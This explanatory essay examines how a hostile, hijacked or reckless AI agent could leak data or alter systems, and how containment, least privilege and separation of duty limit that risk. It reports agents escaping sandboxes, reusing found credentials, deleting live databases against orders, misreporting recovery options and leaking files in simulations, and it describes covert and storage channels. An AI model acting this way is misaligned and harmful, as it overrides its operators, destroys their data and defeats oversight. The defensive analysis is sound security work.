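# Whether a hostile language model could take data or alter systems, and how far it can be contained

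## What a deployed model can reach and what makes it hostile

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what text should follow. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, then adjust it so that it answers questions, follows instructions and writes code. Many companies now connect these models to their email, files, software and databases so that the models can do office or engineering work. Depending on its access, a model might pass a company's files to outsiders or make changes to them that nobody approved.

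Security engineers have long dealt with both dangers, from faulty software and from dishonest staff. Language models add a new difficulty because nobody can yet inspect a model to determine what goals it will pursue. A hostile model is one that pursues goals its operators would reject and would deliberately act against those operators. No public evidence clearly shows such a model operating inside a company. However, tests in the summer of 2026 showed that models can enter other organisations' computer systems. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so, apparently to complete the tasks testers had set them.

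### From text to action

A model outputs text, which has no effect until software or a person acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, gives the basic rule that the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness is the ordinary software around the model that sends it text, reads its replies and carries out any operation that a reply requests in an agreed format. Such a request is called a tool call. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with a harness, making tool calls until the task is finished.

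*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the everyday example of a user asking an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary in a text file. The work might go like this.

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a list of the tools on offer: one to search the mailbox, one to open a message, one to write a file. The model has not yet received any email.
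2. The model returns a tool call that names the search tool and the words to search for.
3. The harness checks the call against whatever rules its builder wrote, runs the search through the user's account, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back.
4. The model returns calls to open the relevant messages, and then a call that contains the finished summary and a file name. The harness writes the file.
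5. The model returns an ordinary sentence to tell the user that the summary is ready. The reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

Every tool call has to pass through the harness, where the operator can inspect or refuse it, but someone else may control that step. Customers' own software runs most tools, while Anthropic runs some, such as web search, on its own servers, and the customer usually learns of those calls after they have finished.

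The third step is also vulnerable because the emails enter the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and no model can reliably tell the two apart. A sentence in an email that reads like an instruction may therefore change what the agent does next.

Tools also vary widely in what they can do. One that looks up dates in a calendar does only that, while one that runs commands on a computer can do anything its account has permission to do. A defender therefore learns more from checking that account's permissions than from counting the tools.

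### Four settings

A platform is the set of computers, accounts, data and services in which a company deploys a model. What a model can read, write and contact there varies widely, and the table below shows the typical reach in four settings.

| Setting | Can read | Can write | Can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat without tools | Its instructions and whatever the user types or pastes | Only its reply | The user |
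| Agent on a customer's platform | The files, mail, code or databases that the customer connects | Whatever the connected accounts allow | Connected services, and outside sites if the customer permits it |
| Agent inside an AI company | Source code, research data and internal services | Code, experiments and sometimes live infrastructure | Internal services, and any outside connections left open |
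| Model in a test sandbox | The test materials and the rest of the sandbox | Files inside the sandbox | Ideally nothing but the service that runs the model |

In the first setting, the model can do harm only if a person acts on its output, for instance by running code it wrote. Few well-known chat products are still this limited. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's chat service also runs code, but in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, without access to the user's own files.

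Models' access varies most on customers' platforms. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, runs on the programmer's own machine and can reach its files, its command line and the network. An optional sandbox (an isolated environment) lets it write only to the project folder and blocks network access by default. Some AI agents in government work with far more sensitive material. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Department of War has put models on classified networks, and that its internal AI service, GenAI.mil, has passed 1.3 million users.

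AI companies have quickly given their models more access to internal systems. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that "today that level of access is routine". Later that year, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a campaign to cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. An automated account does not necessarily belong to a language model, but the campaign indicates that such access had been wider than the company's security staff thought wise.

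A test sandbox ought to be the most closed of the four settings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that execute a model's actions, with internet access switched off for some tasks. OpenAI made an exception for an internal service that supplied software packages, and in July 2026 its models got out through that exception. Anthropic now asks outside testers to permit only one connection, to the service that runs the model, and to keep the keys for that service outside the sandbox. Testers of hacking ability often switch off the safeguards that a released model carries, so a test sandbox may hold a less restrained model than the other three settings do.

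### What there is to protect, and from whom

A threat model describes what a defender wants to protect, from whom, and what that adversary can already reach and do. On an ordinary company's platform, the main assets are customer data, source code and credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove the right to use an account. Credentials matter mainly for the access they give. An AI company must also protect its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A running model can access its own weights only if a tool call can reach the storage that holds them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) separates the theft of weights from sabotage and misuse because sabotage and misuse come from a model in use inside the company, while theft puts the model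 outside the developer's control.

The remaining asset is the integrity of the systems. In security engineering, integrity means that code, data, settings and permissions are as their owners left them, so an unauthorised change breaks it. It is distinct from confidentiality, which means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Exfiltration, the movement of data out of a platform without permission, breaks confidentiality.

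An agent can threaten one of the two aims without threatening the other. One that can read a customer database and open web pages threatens confidentiality even if it cannot alter any records. One that can edit a company's live software but has no outside connection threatens integrity, and may be unable to leak anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a company log of agent misbehaviour that includes examples of both. One agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code. The remedies also differ. Engineers can often restore deleted code from a copy if they notice the loss, but nobody can recall a document that strangers have read. One kind of breach may also lead to the other, since a stolen credential can be used to make changes, and changing a permission can let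 data out.

In this threat model, the adversary is the language model itself. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions propose that engineers treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted program. They put the defence at the "action boundary", the interfaces through which an agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or saves information for later. The software that enforces the rules there must work correctly even when the model attacks it.

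A hostile deployed model starts with access that an outside attacker would first have to gain. Pistillo and colleagues therefore compare it to an insider, a member of staff whose authorised access allows them to do harm, and note that official American definitions of insider risk include people who do harm unintentionally. They call the risk from models and the risk from people "functionally indistinguishable". The comparison is fair as a description of access but fails in other respects. A harness can record every tool call, whereas no employer has a comparable record of an employee's actions. Even so, a program that an agent has started may keep running without further calls. On the other hand, fear of dismissal or prison restrains most employees, and a company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, all with the same defects.

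It is now easier to decide how much skill to assume a hostile model has. During the July incident, OpenAI's models found and used zero-days, software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. OpenAI concluded that without sufficient safeguards its models can exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. A prudent defender will assume that a model knows common software well and may discover a flaw nobody has reported. Its knowledge of a particular platform is likely to be limited at first, since it comes only from training data, instructions and the results of tool calls. An agent that reads internal documents all day will learn more, and Pistillo and colleagues count such understanding of an organisation as a form of access.

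### Four causes of the same act

Suppose an agent's login fails halfway through a task. The agent finds another credential on the machine, uses it, and sends a batch of files to a service outside the company. This could have any of four causes, and the record would look much the same for each. Anthropic distinguishes the same four causes in designing its safeguards for Claude Code.

The model may be hostile and make the transfer to further some goal of its own. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice. Pistillo and colleagues list research settings in which models showed elements of such hostility, blackmailing the people in charge of them, sabotaging work, trying to copy their own weights elsewhere or lying about what they had done. They caution that behaviour in a test built to provoke it does not establish how a deployed model will act.

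An outsider may instead have hijacked the model through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent will read. The attacker needs no access to the company's systems. Sometimes a deceived user delivers the instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that hid the theft of credentials among routine steps. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic said that a human contractor given that script would have done the same.

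A reckless model is still working on the user's task, but takes steps the user would not approve. Anthropic's log includes an agent that hit a login error and searched for other access tokens when it should have asked, and another that retried a failed software release with the safety check turned off. In its preliminary account of its July incidents, Anthropic blamed recklessness and what it calls motivated reasoning, in which models may have explained away signs that they were working on real systems.

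Honest error is the most ordinary of the four. The agent mistakes a shared resource for a disposable one, or another person's work for its user's. When one user wrote "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name.

Recklessness and hostility are the hardest to tell apart. A model that knowingly breaks a rule to complete its task and then hides the violation has deliberately acted against its operators, even if it has no larger aim.

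### Blocking the act, and when the cause still matters

A defence that blocks a harmful act can work without anyone knowing what prompted the act. Anthropic notes that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can steal them, whether the attempt originates with a user, an attacker or the model. The same reasoning supports least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task needs. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in a project's issue list. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in the project. Within those limits, a hostile agent can do about as much damage as a confused one.

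Such defences are worth more than those aimed at a single cause, partly because the cause is often unknown when it matters. Anthropic observes that after a successful hijack, the log records only an authorised operation that succeeded. A month after the company disclosed its July incidents, it still could not say how far its models had understood that they were on the real internet. Training and instructions also shape only what a model tends to do, so they cannot guarantee how it will act. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a checker refuses forbidden requests 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can work on the remaining one per cent.

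But a boundary can only permit or forbid actions, and some harm consists entirely of permitted actions. A coding agent must be allowed to write code, and a flaw it adds deliberately may look exactly like a mistake. A related problem is how to verify that the boundary's rules, written as a formal policy, capture what people meant by them, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats as an open question. When harmful actions pass the boundary, the cause of the model's behavior matters again.

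The cause matters first because it affects how long the trouble lasts. An honest error usually ends when someone corrects it. A hijack ends when someone removes the planted text, although any text saved in an agent's notes will return at the start of each session. A reckless agent may keep going until its task is solved. A hostile model's aims would be in its weights, so they would be present in every copy and every session, even if engineers thoroughly cleaned the files around it.

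A checker that catches most honest mistakes may still miss an agent that hides what it is doing. Mistaken agents have no reason to hide their actions, but in simulations that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues published in 2026, models acting as agents changed code covertly. Anthropic tuned the automatic checker in Claude Code to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, of which it had real examples. The checker missed 17 per cent of a set of 52 real overeager actions, but the agents behind those actions were not trying to get past it. A deliberate adversary would look for the cases that the checker handles badly, so the 17 per cent figure cannot be assumed to hold for one.

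Errors and reckless shortcuts turn up whenever a task makes them likely, in tests as well as in real use, so a long clean record is fair evidence that a model rarely produces them. But a hostile model might behave well until it had better access or weaker supervision, as some human spies did for decades, and a clean record would then be little evidence that it was safe. An operator who finds an honest error can correct an instruction and keep using the model, while one who finds a hostile model has to withdraw every copy, including those that have so far done nothing wrong.

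## How data can leave a platform

The risk that a program will leak the private data it handles is older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described it for the shared computers of the time. A customer gives confidential figures to a program that somebody else wrote, such as one that calculates taxes. Engineers already knew how to stop the program from opening the customer's other files, but it could still do the job badly or send the figures to its owner. A leak is harder to detect because it usually leaves no sign, unlike bad work, which produces wrong results.

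Lampson called the task of preventing the leak the confinement problem. A confined program may stop working, and may get stuck when it tries to escape, but it cannot pass the customer's data to its owner. He sorted the possible ways out, or channels, into three classes:

- Legitimate channels carry information to the owner as part of normal business. His example is the bill for the program's use, which the owner has to see and whose figures could carry a message.
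- Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. A file in the owner's directory is one.
- Covert channels pass through things that nobody intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the machine. Another program on the same machine can measure that load.

Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. He thought this sufficient but quite impractical, because even opening a file means calling the supervisor (today, the core of the operating system), which manages files and shares out the machine's time. A more usable rule, transitivity, lets the program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and that trust is justified only if the supervisor blocks every channel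 that runs through it.

He proposed masking the legitimate and covert channels, which means letting the customer decide what goes into them. For example, the customer can work out the bill from published prices, and the supervisor can make the program run at a pace the customer has set.

Lampson thought the number of channels through a supervisor was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", so in principle engineers could list and block them all. But he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, though engineers have since developed systematic ways to search for them.

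### From the borrowed program to the agent

Lampson assumed that a confined program is memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A language model's weights do not normally change while it works, so the model alone meets this condition. Many agents do not, because their harnesses save notes and past conversations and feed them back in later sessions. Satoshi Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that such a memory can gather facts from many earlier interactions and make them all accessible to one compromised session.

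Total isolation works for a language model as well as it did for Lampson's program. Matsuoka notes that a model without a network connection cannot "phone home" by itself, even if its weights encode malicious intent. But agents are useful because they call other programs, so in practice an operator depends on transitivity and has to trust or confine every tool and service the agent can call. OpenAI had trusted the package service through which its models escaped in July.

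The borrowed program also had an owner waiting for the data, while a hostile model may have no accomplice. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for a model with a hidden malicious policy to leak something: access to a secret, a trigger that activates the policy, authority to act, a permitted way out, and a receiver who can collect or decode the result. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. A model that pursues its own goals would not need anyone to trigger it, but it would still need the other four. The receiver does not have to be an accomplice, and for some goals could be anyone who opens the message.

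### Answers and permitted tools

Every deployed model has at least one legitimate channel, its answers. These let data out if someone not entitled to the data can read them, as might happen when an agent with access to all customer accounts talks to the public. The software that displays an answer can also let data out if it contacts outside servers automatically.

Masking works better for bills than for prose because a customer can calculate the correct bill but needs the model to produce the answer. An operator can restrict the form of the answers, for instance to a choice among fixed options. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could carry no more than a few bits or tens of bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the model writes free text, the operator can review answers before releasing them and withhold from the model anything its readers should not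 see. A reviewer may miss information hidden in an ordinary-looking answer. Even so, Matsuoka expects review and containment to limit leaks sharply when a company runs a chat model on its own machines, because such a model normally has no outside destination of its own to send data to.

With a hosted model, the provider receives the customer's prompts and files as part of the service, and it could keep them even if the model had no hidden defect. A sandbox on the customer's side cannot prevent this, so the customer has to decide what to send and which provider to trust with it.

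A model can send data out of a platform through any tool that transmits something outside it, as long as the model chooses any part of what is sent. Such tools include email and web search, since the search company receives the query. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the ways a tool might pass data outward as "almost limitless". In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had got Claude's web-reading tool to leak a user's name, home city and employer through a flaw that Anthropic has since fixed.

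The usual defence is to let an agent contact only listed destinations. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for programmers' own machines and calls such lists "necessary but not sufficient" when they work by network address. Many parties may share one address, so allowing it can permit more than the operator intended. Sandlock can therefore also check the site, the page and the type of request, but it can check these on an encrypted connection only if the operator has set it up to read the traffic. Even a detailed list of destinations does not control what the agent sends to a permitted one.

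### Shared storage and credentials

Lampson thought storage channels were fairly easy to block once engineers had found them. The hard part was identifying every kind of storage the system maintained. A modern platform has many more kinds, including caches, logs, task lists and shared folders. Any of them can act as a channel if the model can write to it and a less confined person or program can read the result.

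OpenAI found that its agents had used the credentials it had issued them to build a message board in the shared package store, "without exploiting a vulnerability". The agents only needed to get software from the store, but they could also write to it. Such a board connects agents that are meant to work separately, and data can leave the platform through it if any agent that reads it has an outside connection. Read-only access to the store would prevent this. If agents have to write, the operator can give each run its own storage and delete it afterwards.

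Credentials can open channels that the operator never meant the model to have. To open one, the model must find a credential that still works and be able to reach the service that accepts it. If an operator cannot keep every credential out of a coding agent's sandbox, Willison advises tying the remaining ones to accounts that are separate from the live business and have strict spending limits, so that a theft does little damage.

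An operator can apply these measures only to its own credentials. In July OpenAI's agents extended their access with credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, had left exposed on the public internet. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to keep the agents off the internet, because managing its own keys better would not have protected those users' credentials.

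### People and later readers

A model could get data out through anyone who talks with it and can contact the outside world, if it can persuade them. Outbound controls do not prevent this. In Matsuoka's comparison of deployments, a local chat model without tools or a network connection cannot send anything itself, but its user may still disclose something on its behalf.

Among other failures, models in simulations by Lynch and colleagues coached humans to disclose confidential information. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulated case in which a model tried to alert outside researchers to evidence it had found. When that failed, it passed the evidence to a fictional junior employee, encouraged her to raise the concern externally and helped her leak it. Maury Shenk, who runs the AI alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, cautioned against treating the simulation as a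 reliable prediction of how Claude would behave in a real workplace.

The simulation is more informative about the defence than about the model. Blocking the model from sending the evidence out directly did not keep it inside, because someone with more freedom than the model was willing to pass it on. Least privilege helps because a model cannot give a colleague information it has never read. A company can also require a second person to approve any release of sensitive material, whoever suggested it.

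A model's output may outlast the session that produced it. Code an agent writes in a sandbox may later run on a connected machine, and a note it saves may reach another agent with wider access. Data can leave the platform this way if the receiving machine or agent has an outside connection and acts on the output. Matsuoka describes a company whose agents all read the same email, though some can only draft text while others can run commands or send messages. An agent that only drafts text can still preserve a harmful instruction and pass it to one that can carry it out.

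Transitivity also applies here, so anything that processes a confined agent's output should be confined too, unless someone checks the output before it crosses the boundary. Matsuoka recommends recording where each stored item came from and using a control outside the model to govern what agents write to shared memory. Neither measure helps much in finding a deliberate flaw in code.

### Timing and resource use

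An agent that shares a machine with other programs affects how fast they run. If it can control that effect and an outsider can measure it, the two can communicate without a network connection. Lampson argued that any effect above zero, however small, could carry information reliably, though possibly at a very low rate.

Running the agent on its own machine removes most of the resources it would otherwise share. Otherwise, the supervisor can enforce a fixed pattern of timing and resource use, but this wastes capacity because it may require slowing the agent down or adding pointless work. Lampson's less wasteful alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. How useful a given rate is to a thief depends on the size of the secret.

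Wang and Zheng leave side channels, such as timing leaks, outside the scope of Sandlock. This is sensible for most companies, since a model that can already send email doesn't need a slower and less reliable route. Timing leaks start to matter when the operator has closed every other route and the secret is short, such as a password.

### The lethal trifecta and the hostile model

Much of the published work on leaks from agents assumes an honest model and a malicious outsider. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a dangerous combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker might control, such as an incoming email. The attacker can put instructions in that content, known as a prompt injection, to get the model to collect the private data and send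 it out.

Removing any one capability stops the attack. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing. If the agent reads no untrusted content, the attacker cannot instruct it, and if it cannot communicate externally, it cannot send out what it collects.

In the trifecta, the malicious purpose comes from the untrusted content. A hostile model already has such a purpose, so it should need only the private data and a way to send it out. Matsuoka's account of deployments is consistent with this, because it does not make untrusted content a condition for the highest risk. He places that risk in self-hosted agents with tools, when a single session combines access to secrets with uncontrolled authority or outward connections.

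In one experiment, a model also leaked private information on its own initiative, without instructions planted by an attacker. Lynch and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 from its funds. In one run, the model found signs that he was hiding the payment from his investors. It passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure and later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop acting. The model seems to have been trying to protect the investors. The run shows only that such a leak can happen, because the researchers were looking for failures like this one and, for this scenario, published rates of record tampering but not of leaking.

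In 2025, Anthropic tested models by giving them a goal, such as protecting American interests, and a chance to send secret company plans to a supposedly friendly competitor. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that every model leaked the plans in at least some runs. This is weaker evidence for the inference because the testers supplied the goal.

Keeping untrusted content away from a hostile model still has some value. Matsuoka's trigger condition covers models that behave normally until they receive a particular input, which an outsider could send in an email or put on a web page. However, a model with goals of its own can find an opportunity to act during ordinary work. It also has more ways to satisfy the third condition than Willison's attacker, who needs the data to reach him. A hostile model may serve its goals by getting the data to someone else, and it may do so through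 a colleague.

Judging an internal agent by the trifecta can therefore make it look safer than it is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that agents facing the public are more exposed to untrusted inputs, while agents deployed inside an organisation can pose insider threats. An agent that reads only the company's own files and can send email lacks exposure to untrusted content, one of Willison's three capabilities, but it has the two that a hostile model needs, which are access to private data and a way to send it out.

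Progress against prompt injection does not close this gap. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test its Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 models, and all 720 attempts to hijack them failed when the models ran with Claude Code's automatic checker. Willison would like more independent confirmation. Even if others confirm the result, it covers attempts by outsiders to hijack a model, and a hostile model could try to take data without being hijacked.

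Dividing a task into stages helps keep data from leaving if it separates private data from the network. Wang and Zheng propose a defense against prompt injection in which the stage exposed to untrusted content has no network connection, and that content is kept out of the stage that has one. This could still leave one stage with both private data and a network connection, which is all a hostile model needs to send the data out. Sandlock also supports a division in which one stage reads the private data without a connection, and another contacts outside services and receives only what comes through an explicit link. Data could still leave through that link, so it needs to be guarded, especially if the same model works in both stages.

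Willison considers outside communication the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making an agent much less useful, and companies that fixed flaws of this type usually did so by blocking the route by which data could leave. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Willison says it appears to rely on fixed rules rather than an AI's judgement. If so, it should restrain a hostile model as well as a hijacked one. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said that it was "not meant for everyone", because users lose some functionality, and recommended it to people whose position or work puts them at higher risk.

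## How a model can make unauthorised changes

Limits on outgoing connections help keep data inside a platform, but they do not protect it from alteration. An agent often does not need to break in to alter data, because companies give coding and office agents accounts that let them make changes. When an agent tries to write to a file, the computer checks only whether the agent's account has permission. The agent can therefore make a change that nobody approved without failing any technical check.

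### The right to write and the authority to change

Bookkeepers faced this problem long before computers, since a clerk who keeps accounts must be able to write in them. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned the bookkeepers' answer into a model for computer security. Military rules then dealt mainly with secrecy, while businesses usually worried more about improper changes to their records. According to *Access Control*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, the model's central requirement is that no user, "even if authorized", may modify data in a way that loses or corrupts the company's assets.

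Clark and Wilson meet that demand partly through approved procedures. A clerk changes the accounts only by running a program that someone has checked. A payment, for example, has to appear in two accounts, and a program that always writes both entries keeps the books in balance. The system holds a list of who may run which procedure on which records. Nobody on the list has a general right to write to the accounts, so a change made outside the procedures is unauthorised even if the clerk's password would allow it.

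Someone can still use an approved procedure to pay a false invoice, so the security model adds separation of duty, which divides a transaction among several people. One employee orders the goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays, so a thief needs an accomplice. The computer scientist Roger Needham observed in 1973 that a lock with two keys protects against accidents and deception as well as dishonesty. But two copies of the same language model would be poor holders of the two keys, because they share the same defects.

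The rule also fails if one person's permissions are enough to bypass it. In December 2025 engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a system that customers used. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reported that it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. Amazon rejected the account and blamed user error, saying that a misconfigured role had briefly interrupted one cost-tracking service in one region and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. The two accounts differ on whether the AI was to blame, but in both, someone had set the access controls wrongly.

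Clark and Wilson's approach suits work that a business can describe in advance, such as paying invoices, but agents often do work that nobody has described so exactly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with phone apps. Developers can choose an app's permissions beforehand because the app does a fixed set of tasks, whereas an agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task may change along the way. The paper proposes that an authorised user, administrator or developer should set the limits, and that nothing the agent reads from outside should be able to widen them. On that view, a change is unauthorised if it falls outside what those people allowed, even if the account has the technical ability to make it. Some cases will be unclear, such as whether a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder has agreed to let it delete old drafts.

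### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its rights without having any purpose of its own. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an episode from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used its compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. They could name a file where the compiler would write extra output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own folder, which held its statistics and the company's billing file. One customer, who had no right to alter the billing file, named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

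The compiler ran with authority from both the customer and the company and had no way to keep the two apart. Hardy pointed out that the code that wrote the output was correct until engineers gave the compiler the extra permission. An operator who connects an agent to one more service can create the same problem without changing the agent's software. If the agent takes requests from customers while holding the company's permissions, a customer may be able to use it to change records that only the company should change. An attacker can do the same by planting instructions in an email.

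Tymshare's engineers first let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had to protect things other than files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the customer's output.

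A hostile model could pick the wider authority on purpose, so asking it to state which authority it is using would achieve nothing. Capabilities would still help if the operator gave the model only those its task required, although it could misuse the ones it had. A hostile model might also act as the customer in Hardy's story, by sending requests to a program with wider rights. If that program carries them out without checking what the model itself may do, the program becomes the confused deputy.

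### Rights the agent already has

The simplest unauthorised changes use access that an operator has already granted. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. Replit used one database for both development and live use, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent could reach live data. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, by his count, repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

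The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier saved state. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reported that the rollback worked. Replit said it would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

The evidence on what caused the deletion is poor. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. A model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may not describe what produced the deletion. SaaStr's account treats the false statement about recovery as part of an attempt to hide the loss. TechTarget quoted a more ordinary reason from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who said the agent "didn't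 have access to the proper internal docs". That could explain a wrong answer about rollbacks, but not Lemkin's other complaint, that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and reports.

The cause is clearer in a case from early 2026. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to move a website onto the same infrastructure as DataTalks.Club, his platform for online courses. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude had advised against sharing the infrastructure, but Grigorev did not think a separate setup was worth the trouble or cost. Using a management tool that can create or destroy a whole system, the agent deleted the live network and services, a database with years of course data and the snapshots kept for recovery. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which meant the automation could not tell the live system from duplicates it was supposed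 to remove. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* how he later got the database back. The deletion looks like an honest error, and a person made the first mistake.

### Rights the agent finds elsewhere

An agent may also find access rights that nobody meant to give it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found credentials left on the public internet. An agent had already come across unintended rights in ordinary use that April at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system where engineers try out changes. When a credential did not match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

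Crane, the company's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. He had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions throughout the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. In nine seconds the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

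Crane wrote that all of Railway's tokens had such wide powers. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both writers agree that Railway's system carried out the request at once because the token was valid.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, which left his customers without their recent bookings. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Railway restored the missing data within 30 minutes once its chief executive and Crane were in contact, after about 30 hours of disruption.

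When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That explanation is no more reliable than the one Lemkin received, though it fits the task the agent was doing. The search for another token looks reckless, and a mistake about what the volume contained would explain the rest. Crane says the agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands. The agent could break the rule because no software outside the model enforced it.

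Nobody has shown that the agents in any of these cases were hostile. The cases are still useful evidence about access, because the systems that deleted the data would have carried out the same commands from a hostile agent.

### Changes that take effect later

Some changes an agent makes cause no immediate harm. If it gives an account wider access or turns off a safety check, the damage may come days later, and another agent may cause it. If engineers then repair the damaged data without finding the altered setting, the same damage can happen again. In Clark and Wilson's model, only people entitled to approve procedures can change the list of permissions, and they cannot run the procedures they approve. By the same principle, an agent should not be able to edit the rules that restrict it or the software that enforces them.

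A change to code can also take effect later, when someone else runs it. An agent with very limited access rights may write code that a colleague or an automatic system then runs with much wider ones. The usual safeguard is for someone to read the code first, though the reader can mistake a deliberate flaw for an accidental one.

Even a perfect review of a program's source code, the version people write, could miss a flaw, because computers run the version that a compiler produces from it. In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compromised compiler could put a hidden flaw into another program while the source code of both looked clean. He concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects people from "using untrusted code", and that the same problem could arise in other programs that handle programs,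 and even in the low-level code built into hardware.

In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) developed a test for a compromised compiler. An engineer uses a second, independent compiler to rebuild the suspect one from its source code, then checks whether the result is identical to the version in use. A match is good evidence that the compiler corresponds to its source, unless the second compiler has the same hidden flaw. Someone still has to judge whether the source itself is sound.

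Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than inspecting it. An operator who suspects a model is hostile cannot rely on that trust. If the model has worked only on an app, reviewers can concentrate on the app's code. If it could also alter the compiler or other tools that turn source code into running software, they also have to check those tools, or rebuild the app with copies the model could not reach.

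### Changes that a person makes for the model

A model that lacks permission to make a change may persuade someone who has it to make the change instead. It might describe a harmful command as routine maintenance, or report that a test passed when it failed. The employee then follows the proper procedure, and the log shows an authorised change by an authorised person. Separation of duty, which requires a second person to approve a change, helps only if that person checks the facts independently, because two people who rely on the same false summary will probably make the same mistake.

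*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists people among the weak points of any secure system. A user may approve a request without understanding it, and an administrator may set permissions too generously. Deliberate deception by a model would make both mistakes more likely, but a model can also mislead people unintentionally. In the Replit case, SaaStr says the agent's false statement nearly prevented the recovery of the data. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged it. His company now recommends that businesses check an agent's claims about backups against an independent source.

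### Undoing a change and recalling a leak

Unauthorised changes usually leave evidence. A table may be gone, a file may differ from its last saved copy, and a log that the agent cannot edit shows which account made the change. If a good copy survives, engineers can restore the data. A leak may leave the original data unchanged, so the owner may not notice it, and restoring a backup cannot undo it.

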